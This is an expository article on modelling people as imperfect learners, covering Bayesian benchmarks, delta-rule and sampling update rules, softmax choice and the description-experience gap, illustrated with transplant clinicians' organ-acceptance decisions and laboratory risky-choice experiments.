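# Modelling people as imperfect learners, and using the models to flag biases

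## Beliefs, policies and how experience changes them

A transplant clinician who is offered a donor liver can accept it for a patient on the waiting list or decline it and wait for a better one. The clinician makes this choice many times over a career, influenced by what happened to earlier patients. Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning model people in this position, who learn from outcomes as they keep making decisions and may learn too much or too little from them. One reason to do this is that a model fitted to someone's past decisions might reveal a bias or an oversight that the person could then correct.

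Accepting an offered liver and declining it to wait for another both carry risks. Surgeons in the United States performed 11,458 liver transplants in 2024, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Among adults who received a deceased donor's liver in 2023, 6.2% of grafts failed within six months. Adults on the waiting list died at a rate of 13.4 per 100 patient-years. Of the livers that surgeons recovered for transplant in 2024, 11.6% were not transplanted.

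Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, split the decision into parts. The *context* is what the clinician knows before acting, such as the state of the organ, how sick the patient is and whether others have already turned the liver down. The *action* is to accept or decline. The *outcome* is what then happens to the patient, which they measure as survival time. A *belief* is the outcome the clinician expects from each action, whether or not that expectation is correct. The *perceived effect* of accepting is the outcome the clinician expects after accepting minus the one expected after declining.

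A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. Chan and colleagues tie it to the perceived effect τ with an S-shaped curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ − β)))

At τ = β the clinician accepts half the time. If α is large, the choice switches almost completely from "no" to "yes" around that point, and if α is small, it stays noisy. The last component is the *update rule*, which turns an old belief and a new outcome into a new belief.

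### Fixed and changing policies

Under a fixed policy, the probability of accepting a given liver for a given patient is the same in year ten as in year one. A changing (non-stationary) policy depends on the decision-maker's past experience.

In *It's not necessarily science based*, Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine surgeons and ten coordinators from all six adult heart and lung transplant centres in the UK. One surgeon's account illustrates how experience can change a policy. The surgeon recalled using an organ from a donor with asthma, after which the recipient had a "horrendous" time. The surgeon did not know whether asthma was to blame, and knew that the data suggested such organs were usable, but was "much more cautious about donors with asthma" for a good while afterwards. This is one person's recollection, with no count of offers before and after.

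Changes in the organs on offer can also shift acceptance rates, even if clinicians' policies stay the same. In the US, livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped made up 5.8% of adult liver transplants in 2014 and 28.1% in 2024. Kwong and colleagues attribute the growth to wider use of perfusion, which preserves the organ better than cold storage does. The national data do not consistently record which livers were perfused, so an analyst using them could conclude that clinicians had become more willing to take risks when the livers had actually been better preserved.

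### Why most methods assume that learning is over

Inverse reinforcement learning, in machine learning, and the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models, in economics, both try to infer what people want from what they do. Most of this work assumes that the person has finished learning and acts nearly as well as possible. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) write in *Inverse Contextual Bandits* that conventional approaches "almost invariably" treat behaviour as fixed. Even researchers who model people who choose badly tend to hold the policy constant over time, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

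Analysts assume a fixed policy partly because it is convenient. If the policy never changes, the probability of a whole record of decisions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) uses this form for an expert at work. With a learner, the analyst can still multiply the probabilities, but each one depends on all the earlier cases, including outcomes that the learner saw but the record may lack.

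The larger reason is that too many explanations can fit the same behaviour. A clinician who turns down livers from older donors may think these livers fail more often, or may mind failure more than colleagues do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula for counting the unknowns. In a problem with 10 situations and 2 actions, the policy consists of 10 free numbers, but specifying the goals, beliefs and patience behind it takes 211. Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from data on what happens, and attribute whatever those beliefs don't explain to goals.

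That trade-off is sensible for someone who wants a machine to copy an expert, but it defeats the purpose for someone looking for biases, because a false belief appears in the results as an odd preference. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that some assumption is unavoidable but argue that it need not be perfect rationality. One can instead fix the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis that takes this approach. A server plainly wants to win the game, so where they serve is evidence of what they expect to work. Patient survival can serve as the fixed goal in transplantation, though less clearly, since the British clinicians also talked about out-of-hours working and the culture of their teams.

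### Poor choices and poor updates

A decision-maker can make two kinds of error that are easily confused. They can make a choice that is poor given what the evidence supports at the time, or they can change a belief too much, too little or in the wrong direction after seeing new evidence.

*Donor Time to Death and DCD Liver Transplant Outcomes* (2026) documents poor choices. Many clinicians distrust livers from donors who took longer to die after doctors withdrew life support, yet the longer wait did not affect how recipients fared. Where surgeons used the standard rapid method of recovery, clinicians accepted 29.4% of livers from donors who took 15 to 30 minutes to die. The predicted rate was 34.4% if they had treated these offers like those from donors who died within 10 minutes, or about 654 more livers between 2010 and 2024. These numbers don't show how the clinicians came by their distrust.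 They may have overreacted to a few bad cases, or they may have learnt a rule in training and never had reason to revisit it. The surgeon who grew wary of asthma is a better candidate for a poor update, because we can see that one ambiguous case changed the surgeon's belief.

A learner can hold a false belief without having updated badly. A careful learner can have an unlucky run of cases, or can fall into *persistent misperception*, in which the learner's own choices limit the evidence they get. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves that someone who has the right model of the situation and updates it exactly as probability theory requires can still settle near a wrong answer. This can happen when a small revision of belief produces only a small change in action, because the action then varies too little for the learner to learn much from it. The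 proof covers a stable, linear setting in which information comes only from the learner's own actions, and outside data could correct the false belief. Transplant clinicians do have outside data, but a clinician who stops accepting some kind of liver gets no further first-hand outcomes from transplanting it, and the asthma case suggests that first-hand outcomes can weigh more than published ones.

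How to correct an error depends on whether the belief or the update rule is at fault. If a clinician holds a false belief but updates well, supplying the missing data should fix it. If the update rule is at fault, the corrected belief is likely to become wrong again after the next memorable case.

### How far a belief should move

Judging whether someone has updated a belief correctly requires a standard. This matters most for rare events, which people tend to overweight at first and neglect later if none occur. Suppose a clinician puts the probability of graft failure within six months at 5%, and then none of the next thirty grafts fails in that time. The *Bayesian benchmark* is the belief that probability theory prescribes given this evidence and a stated *prior*, the belief held before the evidence.

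A common way to write a prior for the rate of an event is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values between 0 and 1, with two settings, a and b. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain how to read it: a Beta(a, b) prior is worth as much as having already seen a events in a + b cases. Updating is then a matter of adding counts. After r events in n new cases the belief becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and the expected rate is

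(a + r) / (a + b + n)

A prior equivalent to having seen 1 event in 20 cases gives an initial estimate of 5%. Thirty more cases without the event lower the estimate to 1/50, or 2%. A prior equivalent to 10 events in 200 cases also starts at 5%, but the same thirty cases lower it only to 10/230, about 4.3%. If the event then occurred in the next case, the first estimate would rise to 2/51, about 3.9%, and the second to 11/231, about 4.8%.

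| Prior worth | At the start | After 30 cases without the event | If the event occurs in case 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 20 cases | 5% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 10 events in 200 cases | 5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, writes the same result as a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate. The thirty new cases carry 60% of the weight against the 20-case prior and 13% against the 200-case prior.

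So a clinician who worries less after a clean run is, up to a point, doing what the evidence asks. How much less is the whole question, and it has no answer until someone states the prior. Starting from 5%, the benchmark after thirty clean cases can lie anywhere between zero and 5%. Someone whose 5% rested on the equivalent of three or four cases should be down to about half a percent. Without a stated prior, the only movements one could safely call errors are a rise, or a fall to exactly zero. (Zero would be rash in any case: if the true rate is 5%, a run of thirty clean cases still happens about 21% of the time.)

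Real problems show the same sensitivity. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients for imaging. None of the 167 patients who had received it had a serious reaction, whereas the old agent caused one in about 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. The observed rate for the new agent is therefore zero, and a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, the expected risk is 0.022%. They also show that several priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different answers when the count is zero, so using a neutral prior does not avoid the need to choose.

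Following Bayes' rule does not guarantee a sensible belief. Thall imagines an investigator who is sure that a treatment works in 80% of patients, and who holds that belief as strongly as if it came from 100 earlier cases. Twenty patients then take the treatment and none responds. The benchmark, which is the estimate the rule gives for this investigator, is still 67%. The calculation is correct, but most people would say that the prior was the mistake.

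### The forward problem and the inverse problem

With these pieces one can write out a learner's behaviour step by step. In the version that Chan and colleagues use:

1. An offer arrives, with its context.
2. The clinician predicts, from current beliefs, how the patient would fare with this liver and without it.
3. The clinician accepts or declines, and is more likely to accept the larger the perceived effect.
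4. The clinician sees the outcome and updates the belief, which then governs the next offer.

The *forward problem* is to work out behaviour from a starting belief and an update rule. Suppose a clinician watches colleagues transplant a certain kind of liver and will start accepting such livers once the expected failure rate drops below 3%. That takes 14 transplants without a failure if the clinician starts with the 20-case prior, and 134 with the 200-case prior. Between those two points, a clinician with the first prior accepts these livers and one with the second declines them, even though both update perfectly.

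The *inverse problem* is to infer a decision-maker's beliefs and update rule from their behaviour. The analyst has a record of the contexts and actions, and sometimes the outcomes. Chan and colleagues assume that the record includes outcomes, whereas Hüyük and colleagues treat the feedback as internal to the decision-maker and therefore unrecorded.

How much the analyst can recover depends on what the analyst assumes about the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to recover the learner's true goals. The weakest assumption they consider is that the learner's average shortfall against the best action shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can then work out which action is best, but has no general guarantee of finding out by how much. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) assumes far more about how the learner chooses. This lets the analyst try to recover the learner's beliefs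 about how rewarding each option is, including false beliefs, though only up to a constant. Even a good fit supports only a limited claim. Jarrett and colleagues call theirs an "as-if" interpretation, and Chan and colleagues warn that they offer only one plausible explanation of the behaviour.

Suppose a clinician in the Beta example has the 200-case prior but overreacts, counting each new case as ten. After n cases with r failures, this clinician expects a failure rate of (10 + 10r)/(200 + 10n). Dividing top and bottom by ten gives (1 + r)/(20 + n), which is exactly the rate expected by a clinician who has the 20-case prior and updates correctly. If choices depend only on the expected rate, the two clinicians will always behave alike, although the first has a serious bias and the second has none. To tell them apart, the analyst would need evidence beyond the record of choices, such as a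 statement from each clinician, made before the first case, of how much experience the 5% estimate was based on.

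## Rules that describe how people update

The overreacting clinician in the last example departed from the Bayesian benchmark by counting each new case as ten, but most rules that researchers fit to real decisions work differently. In some, people adjust a running estimate slightly after every outcome. In others, people recall a few past cases, either at random or because they resemble the present one. A more flexible approach estimates the form of the rule from data. These rules often predict similar behaviour between rare events, but they can predict opposite reactions just after one.

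### Adjusting a running estimate

The simplest rule needs one number for each option. After every outcome, that number moves part of the way towards what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1, and the gap in brackets is the *prediction error*. For an event such as graft failure, the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimate is a probability. For a gamble, the outcome is the amount won or lost. Wilson and Collins (2019) call this update rule the Rescorla-Wagner rule in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, and others call it the delta rule.

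Suppose a clinician expects 5% of grafts to fail and has a learning rate of 0.1. If a graft fails, the prediction error is 95 percentage points, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, 9.5 points, to 14.5%. Each success then lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value, so it falls to 13.1% after one success and to about 1.8% after twenty.

The same formula shows how much each past outcome still counts. Write Q₁ for the starting estimate and R₁, R₂ and so on for the outcomes. Then

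Q₂ = ηR₁ + (1 − η)Q₁

Q₃ = ηR₂ + (1 − η)Q₂ = ηR₂ + η(1 − η)R₁ + (1 − η)²Q₁

Each new case multiplies all the older weights by (1 − η), so an outcome j cases before the latest has weight η(1 − η)^j, and after n cases the starting estimate has weight (1 − η)^n. The weights always add up to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latest outcome carries 10% of the total, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The outcome ten cases before the latest has 35% of the latest one's weight. With a learning rate of 0.9, it has practically none. Spektor and Wulff (2021) point out in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* that the learning rate sets how many experiences effectively influence a choice.

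The Bayesian benchmark for the rate of an event has the same form, except that its learning rate shrinks as cases accumulate. Someone whose estimate rests on the equivalent of N cases should move it by 1/(N + 1) of the prediction error. With the 20-case prior, that is 1/21 for the first new case and 1/51 for the thirty-first. A person with a constant learning rate of 0.1 treats their estimate as if it rested on nine earlier cases, even if they have seen hundreds. This is sensible when the event's true rate keeps changing, for instance when a new way of preserving livers makes old failures a poor guide. If the true rate is stable, the person's estimate still swings with each run of recent cases.

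The rule is popular partly because it needs little memory. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, add that it can come close to the best choices in a stable setting, and that its calculations correlate with well-documented brain activity. Apart from any noise in choice, its parameters are the learning rate and possibly the starting estimate, though analysts often set the latter to zero. Starting at zero is harmless for some purposes, but when the person is learning about a rare accident, it means they begin by assuming the accident never happens.

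The single number doesn't record how much experience it is based on, so a 5% estimate from ten cases and one from a thousand change by the same amount after the next failure. The basic rule also uses the same learning rate for good and bad news, though some researchers fit a separate rate to each. The estimate changes only when there is a new outcome, so a clinician who declines such livers after a failure can get stuck at an estimate of 14.5%.

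### Recalling a few past cases

In sampling rules, the person stores past outcomes instead of keeping a running estimate. At each decision, they recall a few of those outcomes and choose the option that did better on average among them. In the version that Erev and colleagues call the "noisy-sampler", the person is equally likely to recall any past case and can recall the same one more than once. The number of recalled cases, k, takes the place of the learning rate.

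Small samples tend to miss rare events. If an event happens with probability p, the chance that k recalled cases include no instance of it is (1 − p)^k. A person who recalls five cases will therefore recall no instance of a 1-in-20 event 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* uses the same formula to show that samples usually miss such an event until they exceed 13 cases.

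Suppose someone must repeatedly choose between a certain loss of 1 and a gamble with a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Both options lose 1 on average. If the person recalls five outcomes of the gamble and none was a loss, the gamble appears to have no risk and they take it. If at least one was a loss, its average loss appears to be at least 4 and they choose the certain loss instead. They therefore gamble 77% of the time, as though the loss of 20 were less likely than it is.

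Yet this person has no lasting false belief. The recalled rate of loss is 0% in 77% of decisions, 20% in another 20%, and 40% or more in the remaining 2% or so, which averages exactly 5%. The bias appears because the choice depends only on which option looks better, not on how much better it looks. A rare sample in which the gamble looks terrible counts no more than a common one in which it looks slightly good. An analyst who averaged many of this person's estimates might find nothing wrong with the average.

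The rule requires a lot of memory, since the person must keep every past case in order to draw on a few. Recency also has no effect, so a failure last week is as likely to come to mind as one from ten years ago. And people have nothing to recall before their first experience, so the rule by itself doesn't describe how they react to a risk they have only read about.

The basic version has two parameters, the sample size and an error rate for slips in choice. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes a variant called the Partially Attentive Sampler, which replaces the error rate with a parameter for attention, because people may not consider every option each time.

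### Recalling the cases that look similar

One possible explanation for why someone with hundreds of experiences would use only five is that memory is limited. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) explores another: people may look for past occasions that resemble the present one, and there may be only a few of those.

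In their account, recent outcomes are part of what makes two occasions similar. The rule then works as follows:

1. Note the last few outcomes, say the last three.
2. Find every earlier point at which the same three outcomes had just occurred in the same order.
3. Look at what each option paid next on those occasions.
4. Choose the option that paid more on average.

Matching the latest sequence of outcomes to earlier ones is useful when outcomes follow a pattern. Erev and colleagues imagine a choice between two buttons. Pressing the first gains 4 on every fifth trial and loses 1 on all the others, while pressing the second always gives nothing. By trial 100, most people would presumably have noticed the pattern and would press the first button. Someone who looks up the earlier trials that followed four losses in a row finds nineteen of them, all wins. The random-sampling rule predicts that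 only 29% of people would press the first button, and the adjustment rule only 15%, because both ignore the order of outcomes. These predictions use parameters fitted to an earlier experiment. Plonsky and colleagues found that, across many kinds of changing environments with two options, matching sequences worked better than relying on the latest experiences.

The rule implies that, when there is no pattern to find, the same habit can make people take a risk more readily just after it has gone wrong. Erev and Marx consider an option that usually gains 1 but loses 10 a tenth of the time, which makes it slightly worse than doing nothing. Before the 64th decision, a person following the rule looks back for occasions that came after the same three outcomes as the latest three. If all three were gains, about 44 earlier occasions match. If one was a loss, fewer than 5 do, and a sample that small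 often contains no loss. The option therefore looks profitable about 59% to 60% of the time when one of the last three outcomes was a loss, compared with 49.5% after three gains.

A rule of this kind needs at least one parameter for the length of the sequence, in addition to any for choice noise. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (Hochman and Erev, 2013) studied how long people stick with an option after its rewards stop, and got the best fit with the last four outcomes. Longer sequences pick up more complicated patterns but have fewer past matches.

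Outside the laboratory, similarity surely depends on more than recent outcomes. A surgeon offered lungs from a donor with asthma is likely to think of the last donor with asthma, regardless of what happened to the three patients in between. *Instance-based Learning* describes a rule that can account for this. Recent and frequent experiences come to mind more easily, a similarity test based on features of the situation screens out those that don't fit, and the person blends the rest into an estimate. The analyst must decide which features count. Erev and Marx suspect that people use too many groupings for anyone to map, and they do not present their general account as a theory with testable predictions, since only the simpler models that approximate it produce numerical ones.

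### A memory of unspecified form

All of these rules fit a common template:

new memory = f(old memory, context, action, outcome)

The person's beliefs then depend on the memory. Under the adjustment rule the memory is one estimate per option, under the Beta rule it is two counts, and under a sampling rule it is the whole list of past cases, some of which the person recalls at random. Chan and colleagues have a neural network learn both f and the contents of the memory from the record of decisions, because they doubt that people can carry out exact Bayesian updating and want to allow for biases that no one specified in advance, such as giving too much weight to recent or very bad outcomes.

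The memory must form before the next offer arrives, so it can hold general lessons about livers and patients but no ready-made answer for the next case. The clinician applies those lessons by weighting each feature of the case and adding up the results. Chan and colleagues defend this simple sum by arguing that doctors are unlikely to do anything more elaborate in their heads.

A rule this flexible has no fixed number of parameters, and a neural network will have far more than the two or three in the rules above. It therefore works best with abundant data. With too little, it can overfit, treating chance patterns in the record as the person's habits. It also shares a limitation with the simpler rules. Chan and colleagues assume that people choose what they believe is best for the case at hand, so if a clinician accepts an unusual liver partly to learn how it will do, under their model the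 choice will count as optimism about the liver.

### From estimates to choices

An estimate is not yet a decision. The most common bridge between them is the *softmax* rule. With two options A and B, whose estimated values are Q(A) and Q(B), it gives

P(A) = exp(αQ(A)) / (exp(αQ(A)) + exp(αQ(B)))

If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator, we get the S-shaped acceptance curve from before, with Q(A) − Q(B) as the perceived effect and a threshold of zero. If A looks better by 0.1, a person with α = 10 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with α = 50 chooses it more than 99% of the time. Researchers still routinely combine softmax with the adjustment rule. For example, *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025) compared six models, all of which contain both.

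Under *ε-greedy*, an alternative to softmax, the person chooses the better-looking option with probability 1 − ε and picks at random otherwise. Slips are equally common whether one option looks far better or the two look almost equal, whereas softmax makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. Spektor and Wulff found that ε-greedy fitted their participants better and separated noise from learning more cleanly, although softmax seems more natural.

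Analysts need that separation because noise and learning can look alike. A clinician who accepts a liver in March and declines a similar one in April may have changed their mind, or may have held the same belief throughout and found both offers a close call. Only a change of mind would be evidence of how the clinician updates.

An analyst can also mistake a fast-changing estimate for a choice that is highly sensitive to the estimate. For example, a slow learner might have a learning rate of 0.1 and a steepness α of 20, and a fast learner a learning rate of 0.2 and a steepness of 10. If both expect 5% of grafts to fail and then see a failure, the slow learner's estimate rises by 9.5 percentage points and the fast learner's by 19. Multiplying each rise by the learner's steepness gives the same push against accepting the next liver. The analyst can tell the two learners apart only by watching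 the effect fade. After ten more cases, the slow learner retains 35% of the extra caution and the fast learner 11%.

Sampling rules make the distinction even less clear, because one parameter, the number of cases recalled, produces both the neglect of rare events and much of the variation in choice. Someone who recalls five cases before each choice can accept an option on Monday and decline it on Tuesday, without having learnt anything in between, because different cases came to mind.

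Ignoring habit can also distort the estimates. Erev and colleagues simulated agents that followed the adjustment rule and chose at random only 1% of the time, but sometimes repeated their previous choice out of habit. They then fitted the adjustment rule without allowing for this repetition. The estimated error rate was 40% when the agents repeated themselves half the time and 70% when they did so 90% of the time, so an analyst would have mistaken habit for randomness. The same test with a random-sampling rule gave an error rate of 3% throughout.

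One remedy, used by Wilson and Collins, is to model the habit with a second running number for each option. This number tracks how often the person has chosen the option lately and follows the same adjustment formula as the first. Adding it to the softmax rule raises the number of parameters from two to four, because habit gets its own learning rate and steepness alongside those for outcomes.

### The rules on one stream of cases

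Suppose a clinician has seen 200 transplants of a certain kind, 10 of which failed. The next transplant fails, and the twenty after it succeed. The table shows how the clinician's estimate changes under the Bayesian benchmark and the adjustment rule. Sampling rules don't give a single estimate, so for these the table shows the chance that the cases the clinician draws on include no failures.

| | Before the failure | Just after it | After 10 successes | After 20 successes |
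|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (200-case prior): expected failure rate | 5% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Adjustment (learning rate 0.1): expected failure rate | 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Random sampling (5 cases): chance of recalling no failure | 77% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Similarity (last 3 outcomes): chance that no matching case failed | under 1% | 63% | under 1% | under 1% |

The benchmark hardly moves, because the stream as a whole has one failure in 21 new cases, which is about what a 5% rate would produce.

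Under the adjustment rule, the estimate jumps to almost three times the true risk just after the failure, returns to about 5% after ten successes, and then keeps falling. Since failures occur about once in twenty cases, a clinician who updates this way underestimates the risk much of the time and briefly overestimates it after each failure.

Random sampling predicts neither a jump nor a decay in caution. The clinician neglects the risk in about three decisions out of four both before and after the failure, because one more failure barely changes a record of 200 cases. A novice with a shorter record of 20 cases, one of them a failure, would also start by neglecting the risk in 77% of decisions, but a second failure would lower that to 61%, a modest jump in caution.

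When clinicians match on the last three outcomes, a failure changes their risk estimates only briefly, and for most of them the change is in the wrong direction. After three successes, about 170 earlier cases match, and close to 5% of them failed. Just after the failure, only about nine match. For 63% of clinicians with such a record, none of the nine failed, so the next liver looks safe. The other 37% find at least one failure among the nine, which suggests a risk of 11% or more, so they become more cautious than before. Once three successes follow the failure, clinicians return to the large set of matching cases.

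A flexible memory could reproduce any of these rows, depending on the function that the data favour.

The contrast between the rows depends on the chosen parameters. At a lower learning rate of 0.01, the estimate goes from 5% to 6% after the failure and 4.9% after the twenty successes. In a record of real choices, this would be very hard to distinguish from the benchmark. At a higher rate of 0.9, the estimate rises to about 90%, then drops to 9% after one success and below 1% after two. Spektor and Wulff make a similar point about the people in their data with low learning rates. In a stable setting, a slowly adjusted average, a large random sample and the full record all contain nearly the same information, so any of the three would account for these people's choices equally well.

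## Why rare events are overweighted at first and then neglected

The update rules' predictions differ most for rare events. For a long time, the best-known experiments suggested that people worry about such events too much. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, using hypothetical money. The average loss was the same either way, but only 20% took the gamble, as Erev recounts. People who treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as larger than it is would choose this way, and this could also explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

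Everyone in that experiment read the odds and chose once. People who learn the odds from outcomes tend to make the opposite mistake, choosing as if the rare event were less likely than it is.

### Described and experienced risks

A parent might read that up to 1 in 1,000 vaccinated children develops a high fever, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children may hardly ever have seen it happen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to ask whether two people with equivalent information might still disagree because they learned it in different ways.

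One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa worked on problems that each asked them to choose between two options. Half read the amounts and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind that button. Clicking cost nothing, and these students could continue for as long as they liked before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

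| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | getting nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | getting 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | losing 3 for certain | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | losing 3 for certain | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
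| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | getting 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | getting 32 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than the students who read about it did. The average difference was 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second row was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. Hertwig and colleagues used "rare" broadly, for any event with a probability of 20% or less, and they call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

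Sampling before a single choice is only one way to learn from outcomes. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish three experimental set-ups:

- **Sampling:** people draw outcomes for free, then make one choice that counts.
- **Partial feedback:** every choice counts, and people see only the outcome of the option they chose.
- **Full feedback:** every choice counts, and people also see what the other option would have paid.

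A clinician's decisions on organ offers are closest to the partial-feedback set-up, because declining a liver doesn't show how it would have done in that patient. Hertwig and Erev compared the three set-ups on six choices between a safe option and a risky one, with 20 people in each set-up and 100 rounds per problem in the two feedback versions. In all three, people tended to take the gamble when its better outcome was common and avoid it when that outcome was rare. People who read the odds did the reverse. But people play safer with partial feedback than with full feedback, probably because someone who gives up on an option after a bad result never finds out whether it was just bad luck.

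The average gap is smaller than the 2004 experiment suggests. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, all from studies of the sampling set-up. On the measure most studies use, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, and 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction.

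The gap behind that average differed greatly between types of problem. When people chose between a risky and a safe option, it was about 20 points and grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on this measure. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so they strongly influence the average. Many practical decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance premium, resemble a choice between a risky and a safe option. But a choice between two imperfect livers involves two risky options, so the laboratory results give much less reason to expect neglect there.

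### Whether one person switches

These comparisons are between people who read the odds and other people who learnt from outcomes, so they can't show that the same person first overweights a rare event and later neglects it. To show that, researchers have to follow the same people as they gain experience.

Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016) did this in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* with 125 Israeli students, who faced 30 problems for 25 rounds each. In nearly all the problems, the students knew the exact amounts and odds from the start. For the first five rounds of each problem, they chose without seeing the outcomes. From the sixth round on, they saw after every choice what both options had paid. One problem was the previous section's choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20.

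In this design, a Bayesian who already knows that the odds are 1 in 20 learns nothing about them by watching outcomes, so feedback should not change their choices. Both options lose 1 on average, so neither choice is a mistake in itself, but a shift from one to the other after feedback would be a sign of faulty learning.

A table of the results, *The Thirty Problems Studied in Experiment 1*, gives the choice rates for each block of five rounds. Four of the problems pair a rare event with a certain amount of equal average value:

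| Certain amount or gamble | Chose the gamble, no feedback (rounds 1–5) | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1, or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| Gain 1, or a 1-in-20 chance of gaining 20 | 39% | 38% | 29% |
| Gain 1, or a 1-in-100 chance of gaining 100 | 47% | 40% | 39% |
| Gain 2, or a 1-in-100 chance of gaining 101 (otherwise 1) | 55% | 45% | 42% |

In the first problem, the students became bolder almost at once. When they made their choice in round 10, they had seen only four outcomes of the gamble, and four outcomes include no loss 81% of the time. Most of them had therefore become more willing to take the risk after a few rounds in which nothing went wrong. (About half of the students had worked on other problems between rounds 5 and 6, so some of the boldness may have come from there.)

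In this problem, the evidence that students came to give the rare event too little weight is stronger than the evidence that they gave it too much at first, although the problem is sometimes presented as a reversal. Before feedback, the students were close to indifferent, and Erev, Ert and colleagues see "no indication of initial overweighting" in the first three problems. Only the fourth starts above 50% and ends below it, and its initial 55% is not reliably different from 50%.

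The researchers suggest that the initial overweighting may have been weak because a 1-in-20 chance is not rare enough. Kahneman and Tversky found overweighting with a 1-in-1,000 chance, and in the new data the students chose the rare gains more often at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 20. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that people care less about a rare event when they expect to choose repeatedly, because another 60 people who faced each problem just once showed no stronger overweighting. The shift from overweighting to neglect is therefore best supported for very unlikely events, but for those events the evidence of overweighting and the evidence of neglect come mostly from different experiments.

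Feedback seems to cause the shift. Across nine problems with rare events, the students gave these events slightly more weight as they repeated their choices without feedback, then less once feedback began. Another 29 students received feedback from round 1, and their weighting of rare events began to fall right after the first choice. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup and colleagues (2008) also gave people complete descriptions of the odds, and those who received feedback gave small probabilities less weight than those who did not. Hertwig and Erev interpret that result as a move towards the correct weight, so a drop in weight does not always mean that people are underweighting rare events.

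The neglect also has limits. In another of the 30 problems, students could take 19 for certain or a gamble that paid 20 nine times out of ten and lost 20 otherwise, for an average of only 16. They chose the gamble 13% of the time without feedback and about 21% of the time with feedback. Most students still declined it, even though it paid more than the certain option in 90% of rounds.

### Estimates that do not match choices

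When asked, people who neglect a rare event usually don't underestimate how often it happens. Hertwig and Erev report that people in the sampling set-up give estimates of the frequency of rare events that are about right or slightly too high.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, tested whether the same people overestimate the chance of a rare event and underweight it when choosing. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. Nobody told them the odds, but they saw the outcomes of both options after every round. From round 51 on, they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose 20 in the next round.

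The students' average estimate of the chance of the loss was 27%, though it had occurred in about 16% of the rounds so far. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 on average, much more than the certain loss of 3, yet they took the gamble 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if it were unlikely, and none did the reverse.

Two further experiments by Barron and Yechiam make it unlikely that people took the gamble because they enjoy risk or dislike accepting a certain loss. In one, the students could have 2.7 for certain or a gamble that usually paid 3 but paid 1 with probability 15%. In the other, the alternative to 2.7 was a 15% chance of 18. Both gambles were worth 2.7 on average. People preferred the gamble when the rare outcome was the bad one (81% of choices, pooled with a version of this experiment that used losses), but chose it only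 23% of the time when the rare outcome was the good one. Neglecting the rare outcome would produce both results, but a general taste for risk would not. The students nevertheless overestimated the rare outcome's probability again, at 22% and 21% on average.

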